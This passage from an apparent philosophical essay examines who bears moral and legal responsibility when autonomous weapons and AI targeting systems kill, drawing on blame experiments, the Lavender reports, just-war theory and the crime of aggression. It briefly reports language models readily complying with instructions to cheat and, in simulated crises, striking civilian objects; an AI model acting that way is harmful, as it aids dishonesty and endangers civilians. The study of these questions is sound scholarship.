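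Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the general more responsible if he had sent the robot. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, then about two times in three, someone who read about the robot would rate the general more responsible than someone who read about Woods would. People in the United States and Germany clearly held the general responsible only when he had sent the robot, while people in Japan did so in both versions.

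That is roughly what an instrumentalist would hope for, except that people also blamed the robot. They held it less responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale. Sparrow had supposed that people would balk at holding a machine morally responsible, and an instrumentalist would say the robot should be rated 1.

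When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for the general and the pilot, they found no significant difference between the two versions. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of responsibility to assign, and gave the general some of what they didn't give the robot. They still held him less responsible than Woods, the human pilot, who dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system rather than a human, but their own figures show that people held the general more responsible when he worked with the robot.

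Kneer and Christen suggest that people may blame EMEX2 because they credit such systems with malice or recklessness. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people gave similar amounts of blame to a self-driving car, its manufacturer and its programmer, and the researchers wondered whether blaming the car was a way of blaming the people behind it. If people do the same with weapons, the instrumentalist has less to worry about. Kneer and Christen's results can't show whether they do, because the participants were asked only about the pilot and the general.

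### An honest mistake by an algorithm

The participants who blamed General Smith had nothing at stake. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports an experiment that used real money, though the task was far from war. It was run in 2019 with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on those answers or on answers from a different source. For 76 people, the other source was another participant. For the remaining 73, it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

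Participants could then raise or lower, by up to €4, the pay of the person who had made this choice for them. They set an amount for each possible case without knowing which one had happened. If the outcome was good, it made no significant difference who had solved the puzzle.

When the outcome was bad, people in the algorithm group gave an average of €0.85 to someone whose own answer had failed and €1.30 to someone whose algorithm had failed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. In the other group the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

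The evidence for this is thin, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between the groups, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time.

The result is also the opposite of the one in the war crime experiment, where people blamed the general more for sending a machine than for sending a human. Kneer and Christen call the two findings consistent, but only because they compare the general with the human pilot. The results may differ because Woods killed the soldiers on purpose, which gave people someone obvious to blame instead of the general, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle is an honest mistake. The attack on the ambulance crew is more like the wrong answer, so people might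 not blame the captain for it as readily as they blamed General Smith.

The students, at least, didn't seem to use the algorithm to avoid blame. About 56% of them handed the task to the algorithm and 46% to another person, a difference that could be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they doubted their own answers.

### Asking a machine to cheat

In other experiments, people did behave worse when a machine acted for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which people roll a die in private ten times and report the results. They earn one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they can earn slightly more by lying.

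In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Those with a machine instructed it by writing explicit rules for what to report after each roll, picking a set of examples for it to learn from, or setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated to a machine using explicit rules, 50% of those who used examples and 15% of those who used a dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike telling a machine to lie but are willing to choose a setting that makes it lie.

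The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because only people who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest. Someone who chose the next notch may have been hedging rather than cheating. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. The stakes were only a few cents, so we can't infer from the experiment how officers behave when lives are at risk.

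In a third study, however, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for both a human and a machine, and there was no good evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more often. The human and machine agents differed more in how often they complied. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they earned money for complying. The machines, all language models that are old by late 2026, overwhelmingly complied.

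Suppose state A's general wants the northern road open and doesn't much care who is in the way. The general might hesitate to write "kill anyone on the road", and some captains would refuse the order. Setting a system to prioritize speed over caution avoids both problems. The instrumentalist would rightly hold the general just as responsible for the setting as for the written order, but the general may find the setting much easier to choose.

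### Do people feel that they did it?

Psychologists study the "sense of agency", the feeling of having brought something about. They can measure it indirectly by asking people to judge the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter to those who feel in control. Using this measure, *Only giving orders?* found that people who harmed somebody on command felt less agency than people who chose freely. It also tested whether the lost sense of agency passes to the person giving the order, which would fit the military tradition that officers answer for their soldiers.

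*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), a preprint, reports two experiments in which people seemed to have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave to a computer. The researchers say this agrees with earlier work on people who act together with other people. If so, a captain might feel no more agency over a strike by a sergeant than over a strike by a drone, and armies have long had to hold officers responsible for things they didn't feel they had done.

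People can also judge themselves responsible without having this feeling. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, people who had read an AI's reasoning treated its answers as a guide but did not think they had given up control. One said that "the authorship was mine". This is somewhat reassuring, though people may misjudge how much a machine has influenced them.

### Twenty seconds per target

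*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024) reports interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender, a program that scored almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as possible targets. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since officers still authorised the bombing. +972 Magazine, which published the interviews, wrote in a follow-up that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in the war.

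According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were right. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying evidence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that it was a man, and did dozens a day. He said he contributed nothing as a human beyond "a stamp of approval".

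At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 targets in about 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The officers knew this rate, so their mistaken approvals left no responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes. Whoever approved the policy chose to take that risk, much like a captain who knows the odds for 100 drones.

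It is harder to say whether the officers felt less responsible. B. said the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." But he also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so he may have found it easier because he thought the machine was fairer. Another officer had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," this officer said, which sounds like accepting responsibility, though only afterwards. B. said that on days when Lavender produced too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores, which is a lot like turning the dial in the cheating experiment.

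The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts" and said that analysts must independently verify each target.

Abraham's sources are anonymous, so their claims are hard to check. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent check that its officers then perform in 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also found the accounts "at least partially consonant". Separate interviews with more than a dozen people, reported by the NZ Herald, support the broader claim that the army accepted more civilian deaths than it used to. Some of those people thought automation had made this easier. The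 interviews are weaker evidence for the 20-second figure, which comes mainly from B.

The army's critics largely share its assumption that the machine is a tool. A Human Rights Watch researcher told +972 Magazine that what mattered was how people used these systems, "and those are human decisions". The army uses this assumption to show that analysts remained in charge, while the critics use it to show that analysts and their commanders are to blame. So even when everybody involved accepts the attribution claim, an officer may still approve dozens of deaths a day without much thought.

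### Has an army punished anyone?

It is unclear whether any army has investigated or punished a commander for a killing by an autonomous weapon. The known cases are unlikely examples. The people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia answer to Russia, and Kyiv would have to admit that the trial Kokhanovskyy described took place before it could hold anyone responsible for it.

Armies sometimes investigate mistaken strikes by their own officers. After Israeli forces killed seven aid workers in Gaza in 2024, a retired general's inquiry found that officers had mishandled critical information, according to Bella Caledonia's opinion piece *Lavender the First AI Genocide Device* (2024). Human officers ordered that strike, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if a drone had picked out the convoy by itself. Investigators would then need to ask who had tested the drone as well as who had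 misread the intelligence.

Even if nobody were punished for mistakes made with AI weapons, that would not by itself show that the weapons had reduced accountability. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that when a human soldier kills civilians by mistake, the law usually treats it as an accident and nobody goes to prison. On his view, gaps in accountability for autonomous weapons should worry us only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist for soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, accepts that the gap for soldiers is real but denies that we should tolerate it, and doubts that anyone can cleanly compare it with the gap for autonomous weapons.

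Heller's comparison needs records that armies rarely publish. For a system like Lavender, some would be easy to keep, because software can log when an officer opens a file and when he or she approves the strike. An inquiry with those logs could check whether B. was exaggerating, and could ask his superiors why they thought 20 seconds was enough.

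## Does the machine owe any judgment about the justice of the war?

Present machines owe no judgment about the justice of a war, because only moral agents can owe one and these machines are not moral agents. Nobody would complain that the captain's 100 drones joined an unjust invasion without questioning it. The drones' lack of obligation does not excuse the people who build and launch them, and some future machines may owe such a judgment. Whether human soldiers owe one is a harder question, which philosophers have argued about for centuries, sometimes by comparing soldiers with weapons.

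### Is a soldier like a sword?

Early in the fifth century, Augustine listed exceptions to the commandment against killing in *City of God*. One covers people whom God has specially commissioned to kill. Such a person is "but the sword in the hand of him who uses it", he wrote, and is not responsible for the death. His biblical examples include Samson, who pulled down a building on himself and his enemies. Augustine also excused those who wage war in conformity with God's laws. He held that anyone who kills outside these exceptions shares in the guilt of murder, so he was not excusing every soldier who obeys a king.

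Hobbes argued in *Philosophical Rudiments Concerning Government and Society* that subjects who fight on their prince's orders, in a war they believe to be unjust, do not themselves act unjustly. He held that the sin is the prince's, and that a subject who refuses to fight claims a right to judge that belongs to the prince alone. Yet in Part II of *Leviathan*, he also made every subject the author of everything the sovereign does. He used this to show that a sovereign can never wrong a subject. But it fits awkwardly with excusing the soldier, since authors usually share responsibility for what others do in their name. A sword, unlike a subject, does not authorise what its user does.

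Walzer gave the idea its modern form. In the passages of his 1977 book that The Open University reprints, he describes war as a relation between political entities and their "human instruments". In his view, soldiers are responsible for how they fight but not for the war itself. His example is Erwin Rommel, the German general who fought for Hitler but burned an order to kill enemy soldiers found behind German lines. Walzer argues that if Rommel had been to blame for the war, all his fighting would have been murder, and sparing prisoners would have made him like a man who breaks into a house and kills everyone except the children. We don't see him that way, because he served the German state and did not rule it.

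Walzer excuses soldiers who fight in an unjust war partly because they are often very young, patriotic and afraid, and have little way of knowing whether their war is just. He also cites Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, who thought a state would be in grave danger if its subjects fought only after the prince had satisfied them that the war was just. Vitoria concluded that subjects in doubt must fight and that the guilt falls on their leaders. But Walzer doesn't regard soldiers as mere weapons. He holds them responsible for choosing whether to kill a prisoner, and doesn't accept orders as a defence.

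The philosopher Jeff McMahan denies that soldiers can leave it to their leaders to judge whether the cause is just. If a malicious stranger attacks you and you fight back, you keep your right not to be attacked. Likewise, B's soldiers keep that right when they resist an invasion, so the captain wrongs them by killing them, however carefully the drones avoid civilians. The Open University course gives the example of the Warsaw Ghetto, where in 1943 Jewish fighters tried to kill the German soldiers who had come to send them to extermination camps. Their resistance gave the Germans no right to kill them.

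McMahan does not conclude that every soldier on the unjust side deserves blame. Someone who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink does something wrong but has an excuse, and a soldier whose government has lied to him or forced him to fight may have one too. McMahan thinks Walzer confuses this kind of excuse with permission. He also doubts that ignorance excuses as many soldiers as people suppose. Soldiers can ask whether the war is on their home territory, whether they are fighting beside a local army, and what bodies such as the UN and Human Rights Watch think of it. These tests are rough, since an army that rescued a neighbour from genocide would also be fighting abroad. Still, A's captain is about to release drones on B's side of the border and has good reason to ask these questions.

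### Obeying a fair decision

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, Estlund takes a position between Walzer's and McMahan's. He argues that soldiers can have a moral duty to obey even lethal orders in an unjust war, but only under demanding conditions. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* gives two of these conditions. The soldiers must be citizens of a democratic state whose laws and policies tend to track what ought to be done, and the order must result from an honest mistake about the justice of the war. A prison guard is in a similar position if a fair trial has convicted an innocent man.

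The captain can't use this defence, because A's president wanted territory and was not acting on a mistake. If A were a decent democracy whose parliament had debated openly and wrongly concluded that B was about to attack, the captain would have a duty to launch the drones, even though B's soldiers ought not to die. Estlund thinks real declarations of war have often lacked this authority. His later paper, *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), defends the idea that in principle soldiers may have a duty to obey, and therefore a permission to kill, even when they know they have been ordered to kill people who ought not to be killed.

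Soldiers who accept Estlund's view still have to judge whether their state decided fairly and honestly. Lefkowitz (2010) argues that the theory leaves room for individuals to assess the justice of the wars they fight. Walzer, McMahan and Estlund disagree about how much soldiers must judge, but all three are writing about people who can make such judgments.

### The argument about machines

The instrumentalist can avoid this dispute with a short argument:

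- Only a moral agent can owe a judgment about whether a war is just.
- A military AI is a weapon and not a moral agent.
- Therefore, a military AI owes no such judgment.

Walzer and McMahan can both accept that the machine owes no judgment about the justice of the war. Walzer doesn't demand this judgment from an infantryman, so he has no reason to demand it from a drone. McMahan demands it from soldiers because they can recognise that their orders are to kill innocent people, and he needn't demand it from a drone, which doesn't recognise this. Estlund's question of whether a citizen has a duty to obey a democracy doesn't arise, because a drone is not a citizen.

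The comparison between soldiers and swords fails because a soldier can understand an order and refuse it. The comparison is almost literally true of the captain's drones, but calling a drone a weapon adds little to the instrumentalist's argument. States that kept slaves classed them as property, and the slaves were still moral agents. An army could likewise keep listing a machine as a weapon after it had become a moral agent. The argument therefore rests on the claim that the machine is not a moral agent, and the instrumentalist has to defend that claim by showing what the machine lacks.

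### A planning system that objects to the war

It is easy to show what a drone lacks if it only matches vehicles against patterns. It is harder to show what the general's planning agent lacks, since it runs on a large language model. Suppose the general asks it for a plan to invade B, and it refuses, replying that B has attacked nobody and that seizing territory is not a just cause. Militaries are already developing software for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which language models would draft operations plans and orders.

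The system seems to have done what McMahan wants soldiers to do. Whether it owed the general that answer depends on whether it can have duties at all. Skerker and colleagues' objection to killing by drone relies on the claim that machines cannot bear duties, and they list ten conditions for bearing one. Five concern responsibility in general. A responsible agent can act intentionally and voluntarily, is physically free to act or refrain, understands roughly how its actions affect others, can form a specific intention and carry it out, and can form intentions because it recognises reasons for them.

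The other five make up what they call moral maturity. A mature agent largely controls its impulses, has interests that matter morally, and appreciates the rights and duties that bear on its own and others' interests. It can also judge when duty requires it to hold back, and can weigh whether to use its rights when doing so will affect other people. For example, a landlord entitled to evict a tenant may decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill.

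For the sake of argument, Skerker and colleagues grant that a future weapon might have functional equivalents of the general capacities for responsibility, so that it acts just as a responsible agent would. They set aside impulses, which robots don't have in the relevant sense, and the exercise of rights, because they are asking whether a weapon has a right to kill in the first place. The remaining questions are whether the machine has interests, appreciates rights and duties, and can hold back for the right reasons.

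The planning agent can hold back in a sense, since it dropped the task the general had set. Skerker and colleagues accept that a machine can do this much, but they think moral maturity takes more. A little boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences might deserve praise for obedience, but he has not shown moral maturity. They argue that a machine can follow moral rules without understanding them as moral rules. They think it can't tell moral rules apart from the rules of a game or of matching shirts and ties, as any mentally normal adult can.

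A current language model would pass a written test of this, since it can explain at length why killing a prisoner is worse than wearing the wrong tie. Skerker and colleagues could fairly reply that it may still not appreciate the difference. On their account, we learn to appreciate the value of a life from the value our own lives have for us. We know that we will die, and we have projects that we chose, worked at and sometimes saw fail. We then realise that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. If a machine can't fear death or enjoy being alive, it can't learn this from its own case, even if it can log everything it does.

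This is a good reason to deny that present systems have duties, but a weaker reason to deny that any machine ever could. Skerker and colleagues write that it seems "incredible" to them that a weapon could value its own existence, partly because they doubt that it could feel anything. They admit that philosophers disagree about what responsibility requires and that the future of these weapons is uncertain. An instrumentalist who extends the claim to any machine, "however sophisticated," needs a stronger argument than that such a machine is hard to imagine.

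Their standard may also exclude too many humans. They say that sociopaths who kill for pleasure can't have duties. But if a sociopath in the captain's company shot a prisoner for fun, most of us would say he had broken a duty, whatever he was able to feel. If we are right, people can have duties without appreciating the value of the lives those duties protect, and the machine's lack of feeling doesn't by itself settle whether it can have duties.

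The instrumentalist would then need to rely on something else the machine lacks, and the most promising candidate is the ability to act on a reason because one recognises it as a reason. This ability is hard to check from outside. A system that declines because its developers trained it to avoid certain requests could send the general the same reply as one that understood what was wrong with the invasion. Even if training produced the refusal, the machine may still have this ability, because children trained with rewards and punishments can grow up to understand why hitting is wrong.

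### Would an army want a machine that could judge?

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, offers instrumentalists a practical argument. Like Heyns, he distinguishes technical autonomy from real autonomy, which would let a machine reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. He thinks this would make the machine too unpredictable to be useful as a weapon. If so, no army would want a machine that could owe a judgment about the justice of the war.

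Armies have always used human soldiers, who can also reflect and disagree. They might acquire a machine with these abilities unintentionally if they kept buying more capable planning software. However, unpredictability is not evidence of moral agency. A horse may bolt under fire, and the planning agent might refuse to help B defend itself because somebody wrote its instructions badly.

Even if the machine were a moral agent, it might owe no judgment about the justice of the war, since Walzer argues that human soldiers owe none. So the claim that it owes none would be false only if it were a moral agent and McMahan were right that soldiers do owe such a judgment.

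However, Walzer's reasons apply less well to machines. A machine would not be young or afraid of a court martial, and it could read everything the UN had published about the conflict in seconds. Vitoria feared for a state whose subjects want reasons before they fight. That concern would still apply, perhaps more strongly, since all the machines in an army running on one model might refuse at the same time.

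### Producing an assessment and owing one

Tax software calculates what you owe without owing anything itself. Similarly, the planning agent's reply to the general can be a correct assessment of the war even if the agent didn't owe anyone an assessment. Someone can also owe an assessment and never make one. On McMahan's view, a soldier who fights for A without ever asking why has done this.

The machine's assessment still matters because people who have read its list of reasons why an invasion is unjust can hardly plead ignorance. It would be reckless for a general to ignore that list because it came from a machine, just as it would be reckless to ignore a smoke alarm.

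How much weight a system's assessment of a war's justice deserves depends on how the system works and who set it up. Walzer remarks that modern princes give their subjects reasons for their wars, "though not always honest ones". A government that chose the model and the documents it could read might easily end up with software that approved of every war the government started. Its captains would then have a better excuse for fighting, but the officials who set up the system would be more to blame.

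Drinkall's experiments suggest another reason for caution, although they concern conduct in war, not the justice of its cause. He ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for the countries involved. All three models he tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

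These models are old by late 2026, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. His results do show that it would be unwise to assume that a system will follow a rule because it can explain it. He concludes that anyone who selects a model for deployment is choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The results can't show that the models had no duties, since people often break their duties.

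### Why not build in a check on the cause?

Engineers have proposed building respect for the rules of war into weapons, so one might ask why they shouldn't also build in respect for the rules about starting a war. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed giving robots an "ethical governor". *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls it the "Ethical Adaptor" and explains how it would work. Engineers would program in the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The robot could fire only if the attack complied with all of them, and would hold fire when uncertain about the target. A human operator could override it, but the robot would warn them that the attack may be a war crime.

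Arkin asks only that such a robot do better than the average soldier. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* discusses the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It argues that a drone of Arkin's design, with the hospital listed as a no-fire area, would not have fired on its own. The captain's drones would probably have spared the ambulance too, if it had a red cross on its roof and their cameras could read it. Critics reply that sensors often can't tell fighters from civilians, and that nobody can write a rule for every situation. These objections to relying on the governor are serious in a crowded city, but weaker where it only has to recognise a large painted symbol.

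All of Arkin's rules concern conduct within war (in bello), so the governor would not have stopped the drones from entering B and attacking its soldiers. This can look inconsistent, because engineers who can program a rule against attacking hospitals could also program a simple rule against invasions, such as one that prevents A's drones from firing outside A's borders.

McMahan's view strengthens the objection. He argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause seldom have legitimate targets, because the soldiers on the other side have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked. If he is right, a governor that correctly followed the principle of distinction would have stopped A's drones from killing both B's soldiers and the ambulance crew. An engineer who programs a drone to distinguish only between soldiers and civilians is therefore assuming Walzer's view.

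The instrumentalist can reply that building a constraint into a machine does not give the machine a duty. A speed limiter keeps a lorry from going too fast, but the lorry has no duty to obey the speed limit. Similarly, engineers could add a rule about borders to the governor without making the drone owe anyone a judgment. The instrumentalist is therefore consistent about what the machine owes, which is nothing under either kind of rule.

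This reply works less well for a check that assessed the war's cause. Engineers can decide in advance where the border is, but not whether a future war will be a last resort or will avert more harm than it creates, because that depends on events that haven't happened. A system that weighed these things would be making a judgment when the war began, much as the planning agent did when it answered the general. It might still owe nobody that judgment, but the comparison with a safety catch can't show this, so the instrumentalist would have to go back to arguing that the machine is not a moral agent.

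The reply also doesn't explain why engineers should leave out a check on whether the cause is just, though there are some practical reasons. A camera can see a red cross on a roof, but much of the evidence about the cause is in intelligence reports that A's own government controls. Skerker and colleagues point out that no international body with enforcement powers can say definitively which side's war is just. And a president who plans to invade his neighbour won't buy drones programmed not to cross the border, or will have somebody remove the rule.

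It is also unclear what the check should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Arkin's robot holds fire when in doubt, which usually does little harm if the doubt is about one vehicle. Vitoria told subjects to fight when in doubt, because he feared for a state whose soldiers wouldn't. In the first days of a war, it is often unclear who did what. If B's drones held fire until the facts were clear, A could paralyse B's defence by spreading a plausible story about a border incident. A simple rule about borders would avoid this, but it would also stop B from attacking the depots in A that supply the invasion.

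### What the makers and users still owe

A drone has no duties, but using one doesn't change the captain's. If McMahan is right, a captain about to launch 100 drones must ask whether the invasion is just, as a captain about to lead 100 soldiers must. The soldiers would also owe that judgment, so replacing them with drones reduces the number of people who owe it from 101 to one. Whether unjust wars become easier to wage when fewer people might refuse is a separate question. If Walzer is right, neither the captain nor the soldiers owe a judgment about the war's justice, so replacing the soldiers with drones doesn't change who owes it.

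The engineers who write a drone's targeting software can ask who is buying the drones and what that government has done to its neighbours, even though they can't judge a war that hasn't begun. Their company can refuse the sale or attach conditions to it, as Anthropic did with two uses of Claude, and none of this requires the drone to judge anything.

The people who set up planning software also have to decide whether it may comment on the justice of a war. Suppose the general tells the contractor to make sure it never does. On the instrumentalist view, this doesn't wrong the machine, and it may even be sensible if the comments are unreliable. But if the general gives the instruction because he expects the software's comments to be critical of the invasion, he can't later use ignorance as an excuse.

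## Does all responsibility for the war stay with political and military leaders?

In international criminal law, responsibility for the war stays almost entirely with leaders, because only people who lead a state can be guilty of the crime of aggression. A court could convict A's president of the invasion, but not the captain who released the drones. People who say all responsibility stays with leaders are usually making a broader claim about moral responsibility. That claim depends on Walzer's premise that people who fight a war aren't responsible for whether its cause is just, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the drones are weapons.

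### A crime that only leaders can commit

Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, as reprinted in crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*, defines the crime as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression whose "character, gravity and scale" make it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The defendant must also have been in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action, as A's president clearly was. The acts that count include "the use of any weapons" against another state's territory, so the president couldn't escape liability by pointing out that no soldier of A had crossed the border.

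Most criminal laws also cover people who help commit a crime. A companion amendment to the statute instead limits every form of participation in aggression to leaders. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2011) therefore called aggression solely a "leadership crime" that would never cover ordinary soldiers. The captain can't be an accomplice to aggression, even if they know that the invasion is unjust.

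American judges at Nuremberg introduced this limit when they tried managers of the chemical company IG Farben for helping to wage aggressive war. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law*, points out that neither the charter for the main trial of Nazi leaders nor the law for the later American trials contained it. The judges noticed that the law, read literally, would make criminals of every German private, farmers who grew more food for the army, and housewives who saved fat for making munitions. They found this unthinkable and confined the crime of waging aggressive war to those who had planned it or led the country into it.

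Another tribunal widened the limit in the High Command case, the trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior German officers. According to the judgment in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and Thirteen Others* (1949), an officer was guilty if he knew that a war of aggression was intended, had the power to "shape or influence" the policy behind it, and either furthered that policy or failed to influence it against the war when he could have. Rank alone was not enough, and the judges acquitted all the defendants of aggression because none had been at the policy level.

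The judges reasoned that a soldier or officer below the policy-making level is only the policy makers' "instrument", bound by military discipline. An instrumentalist says almost the same thing about a drone. But the judges also wrote that the commanders should have refused to carry out the policy, and that their failure to do so was "morally reprimandable". It makes no sense to reprimand a literal instrument. The judges exempted these officers because they thought international law had not yet developed far enough to punish them, so their judgment only weakly supports the idea that such officers bear no moral responsibility for the war.

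The test also leaves the position of A's general uncertain. Telford Taylor, who led the American prosecutions, later asked whether Karl Dönitz, whom the main tribunal had convicted, was any more a policy maker than Otto Schniewind. Schniewind was acquitted of this charge, although his naval staff had produced the plan to invade Norway and Denmark. The Rome Statute's wording on control and direction looks even narrower than a power to influence policy. If the general only planned a campaign that the president had ordered, a court might well acquit him.

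State A is responsible too, since its army's conduct counts as its own, and it may have to pay reparations. The High Command judges refused to let this replace individual guilt. A state is "inanimate", they wrote, and can't make plans or feel fear except through the people who act for it, so blaming the state alone would be "legal shadow-boxing". The Pentagon's manual also uses the word "inanimate" to explain why a weapon can't have obligations. But states have legal obligations, so being inanimate can't be the whole reason a weapon has none.

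### Why protect soldiers who refuse to fight?

Soldiers have a clear right to refuse an order to kill prisoners, but they have no such right to refuse to join a criminal invasion, and in most countries refusing is a crime. In *Why Have We Criminalized Aggressive War?* (2017), the legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum argued that the law's reasons for punishing aggression are also reasons to protect soldiers who refuse to take part.

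Dannenbaum's case depends on what makes aggression criminal. The usual view, which Walzer shares, is that it wrongs the invaded state. Some who hold this view think an individual soldier is about as remote from that wrong as a taxpayer. Dannenbaum replies that other violations of sovereignty are not international crimes. He thinks aggressive war is different because it involves killing people without justification, which would also explain why it belongs on the same list as genocide and crimes against humanity. If he is right, soldiers are very close to the crime, since they do the killing.

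The two accounts give different results when an invader meets no resistance. Suppose B's government gave up its border province without a fight, and A took it without killing anybody. Dannenbaum would call this a serious breach of international law that probably falls short of the crime of aggression. But Heller reports that the judges in a Nuremberg trial of German ministers and officials convicted two men over the takeovers of Austria and Czechoslovakia, although neither country had fought back. The judges held that frightening a victim into submission is no less wrong than defeating it by force. Dannenbaum concedes that one could adopt a lower threshold and count some bloodless invasions as criminal because of the violence they threaten.

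He does not want to prosecute the captain. Few soldiers know enough about the legality of their war to deserve punishment, and courts could not reliably pick out those who do. Immunity also gives soldiers on the unjust side a reason to keep following the rules, since they would have less to lose by killing prisoners if they already faced prison for fighting. But these reasons for not punishing soldiers who obey do not justify punishing soldiers who refuse.

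Courts have mostly reasoned that soldiers have no right to refuse an aggressive war because they have no legal duty to refuse it. Dannenbaum notes that after 1945 they applied this reasoning even to Germans who had refused to fight for Hitler. He found two isolated exceptions. Canada granted asylum in 1995 to Mohammed Al-Maisri, a Yemeni who had deserted from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A German court upheld Major Florian Pfaff's refusal to support the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq.

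Dannenbaum's later book, *The Crime of Aggression, Humanity, and the Soldier*, treats armies' need for obedience as the best defence of the present law. If many soldiers judged for themselves whether a war was legal and refused to fight, an army might break down even in a lawful war of defence. He answers that this shows at most that states may have to force some soldiers to do wrong, not that those soldiers do nothing wrong. He proposes a compromise. A soldier could refuse before deployment on the grounds that the war was illegal, but would go to prison like anyone else who refused. If a commission of inquiry found after the war that the soldier had been right, the state would clear the soldier's record. Only soldiers who were very confident that the war was illegal would take that risk.

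Dannenbaum thinks unmanned weapons undermine the argument from obedience. A captain far from the fighting can make decisions without being influenced by danger or the need to hold a unit together under fire, and the army could put somebody else at the console if the captain refused. This seems right as long as replacements are easy to find. In an army that relied on a handful of trained operators, one refusal might remove more firepower than the refusal of a whole infantry company.

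### Who shares responsibility for the invasion?

The claim that responsibility "stays with" leaders could mean that they can't pass it to a machine, or that nobody below them has any. An instrumentalist can easily defend the first reading, since a weapon cannot take over anybody's responsibility. The second reading is about people, such as captains and drone crews, and we can't infer anything about what they are responsible for from the nature of the weapon.

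The attribution claim even makes the ambitious reading harder to defend. If the drone's killing of B's soldier is the captain's act, then the captain kills people in the invasion, which consists largely of such acts. The captain can avoid sharing responsibility for the invasion only if those killings are not wrongs the captain must answer for.

Walzer, as quoted by Dannenbaum, supplies the missing premise that soldiers are responsible only for "their own sphere of activity", and so only for how they fight. McMahan rejects this premise.

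The table applies both theories to the invasion of B, carried out either by 100 soldiers or by 100 drones. Each entry shows whether a person or thing is morally responsible for the war itself, not for how it is fought. Neither theory was developed with programmers in mind, so the entries for programmers extend the two philosophers' views.

| | Walzer, with soldiers | Walzer, with drones | McMahan, with soldiers | McMahan, with drones |
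|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General | Borderline | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Captain | No | No | Yes, perhaps with an excuse | Yes, perhaps with an excuse |
| Programmer | Not involved | No | Not involved | Only with reason to expect an unjust war |
| The 100 soldiers or drones | No | No | Yes, often with an excuse | No |

Walzer thinks generals may "straddle the line" between those who are responsible for a war and those who aren't, so on his view a general is a borderline case whether commanding soldiers or drones.

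On McMahan's view, replacing the 100 soldiers with drones changes the captain's own part in the killing, but it doesn't transfer the soldiers' shares of responsibility to the captain. Soldiers ordered to kill could each refuse. If the attribution claim is true, a captain who uses drones does the killing, and nobody else's choice comes between the order and the death.

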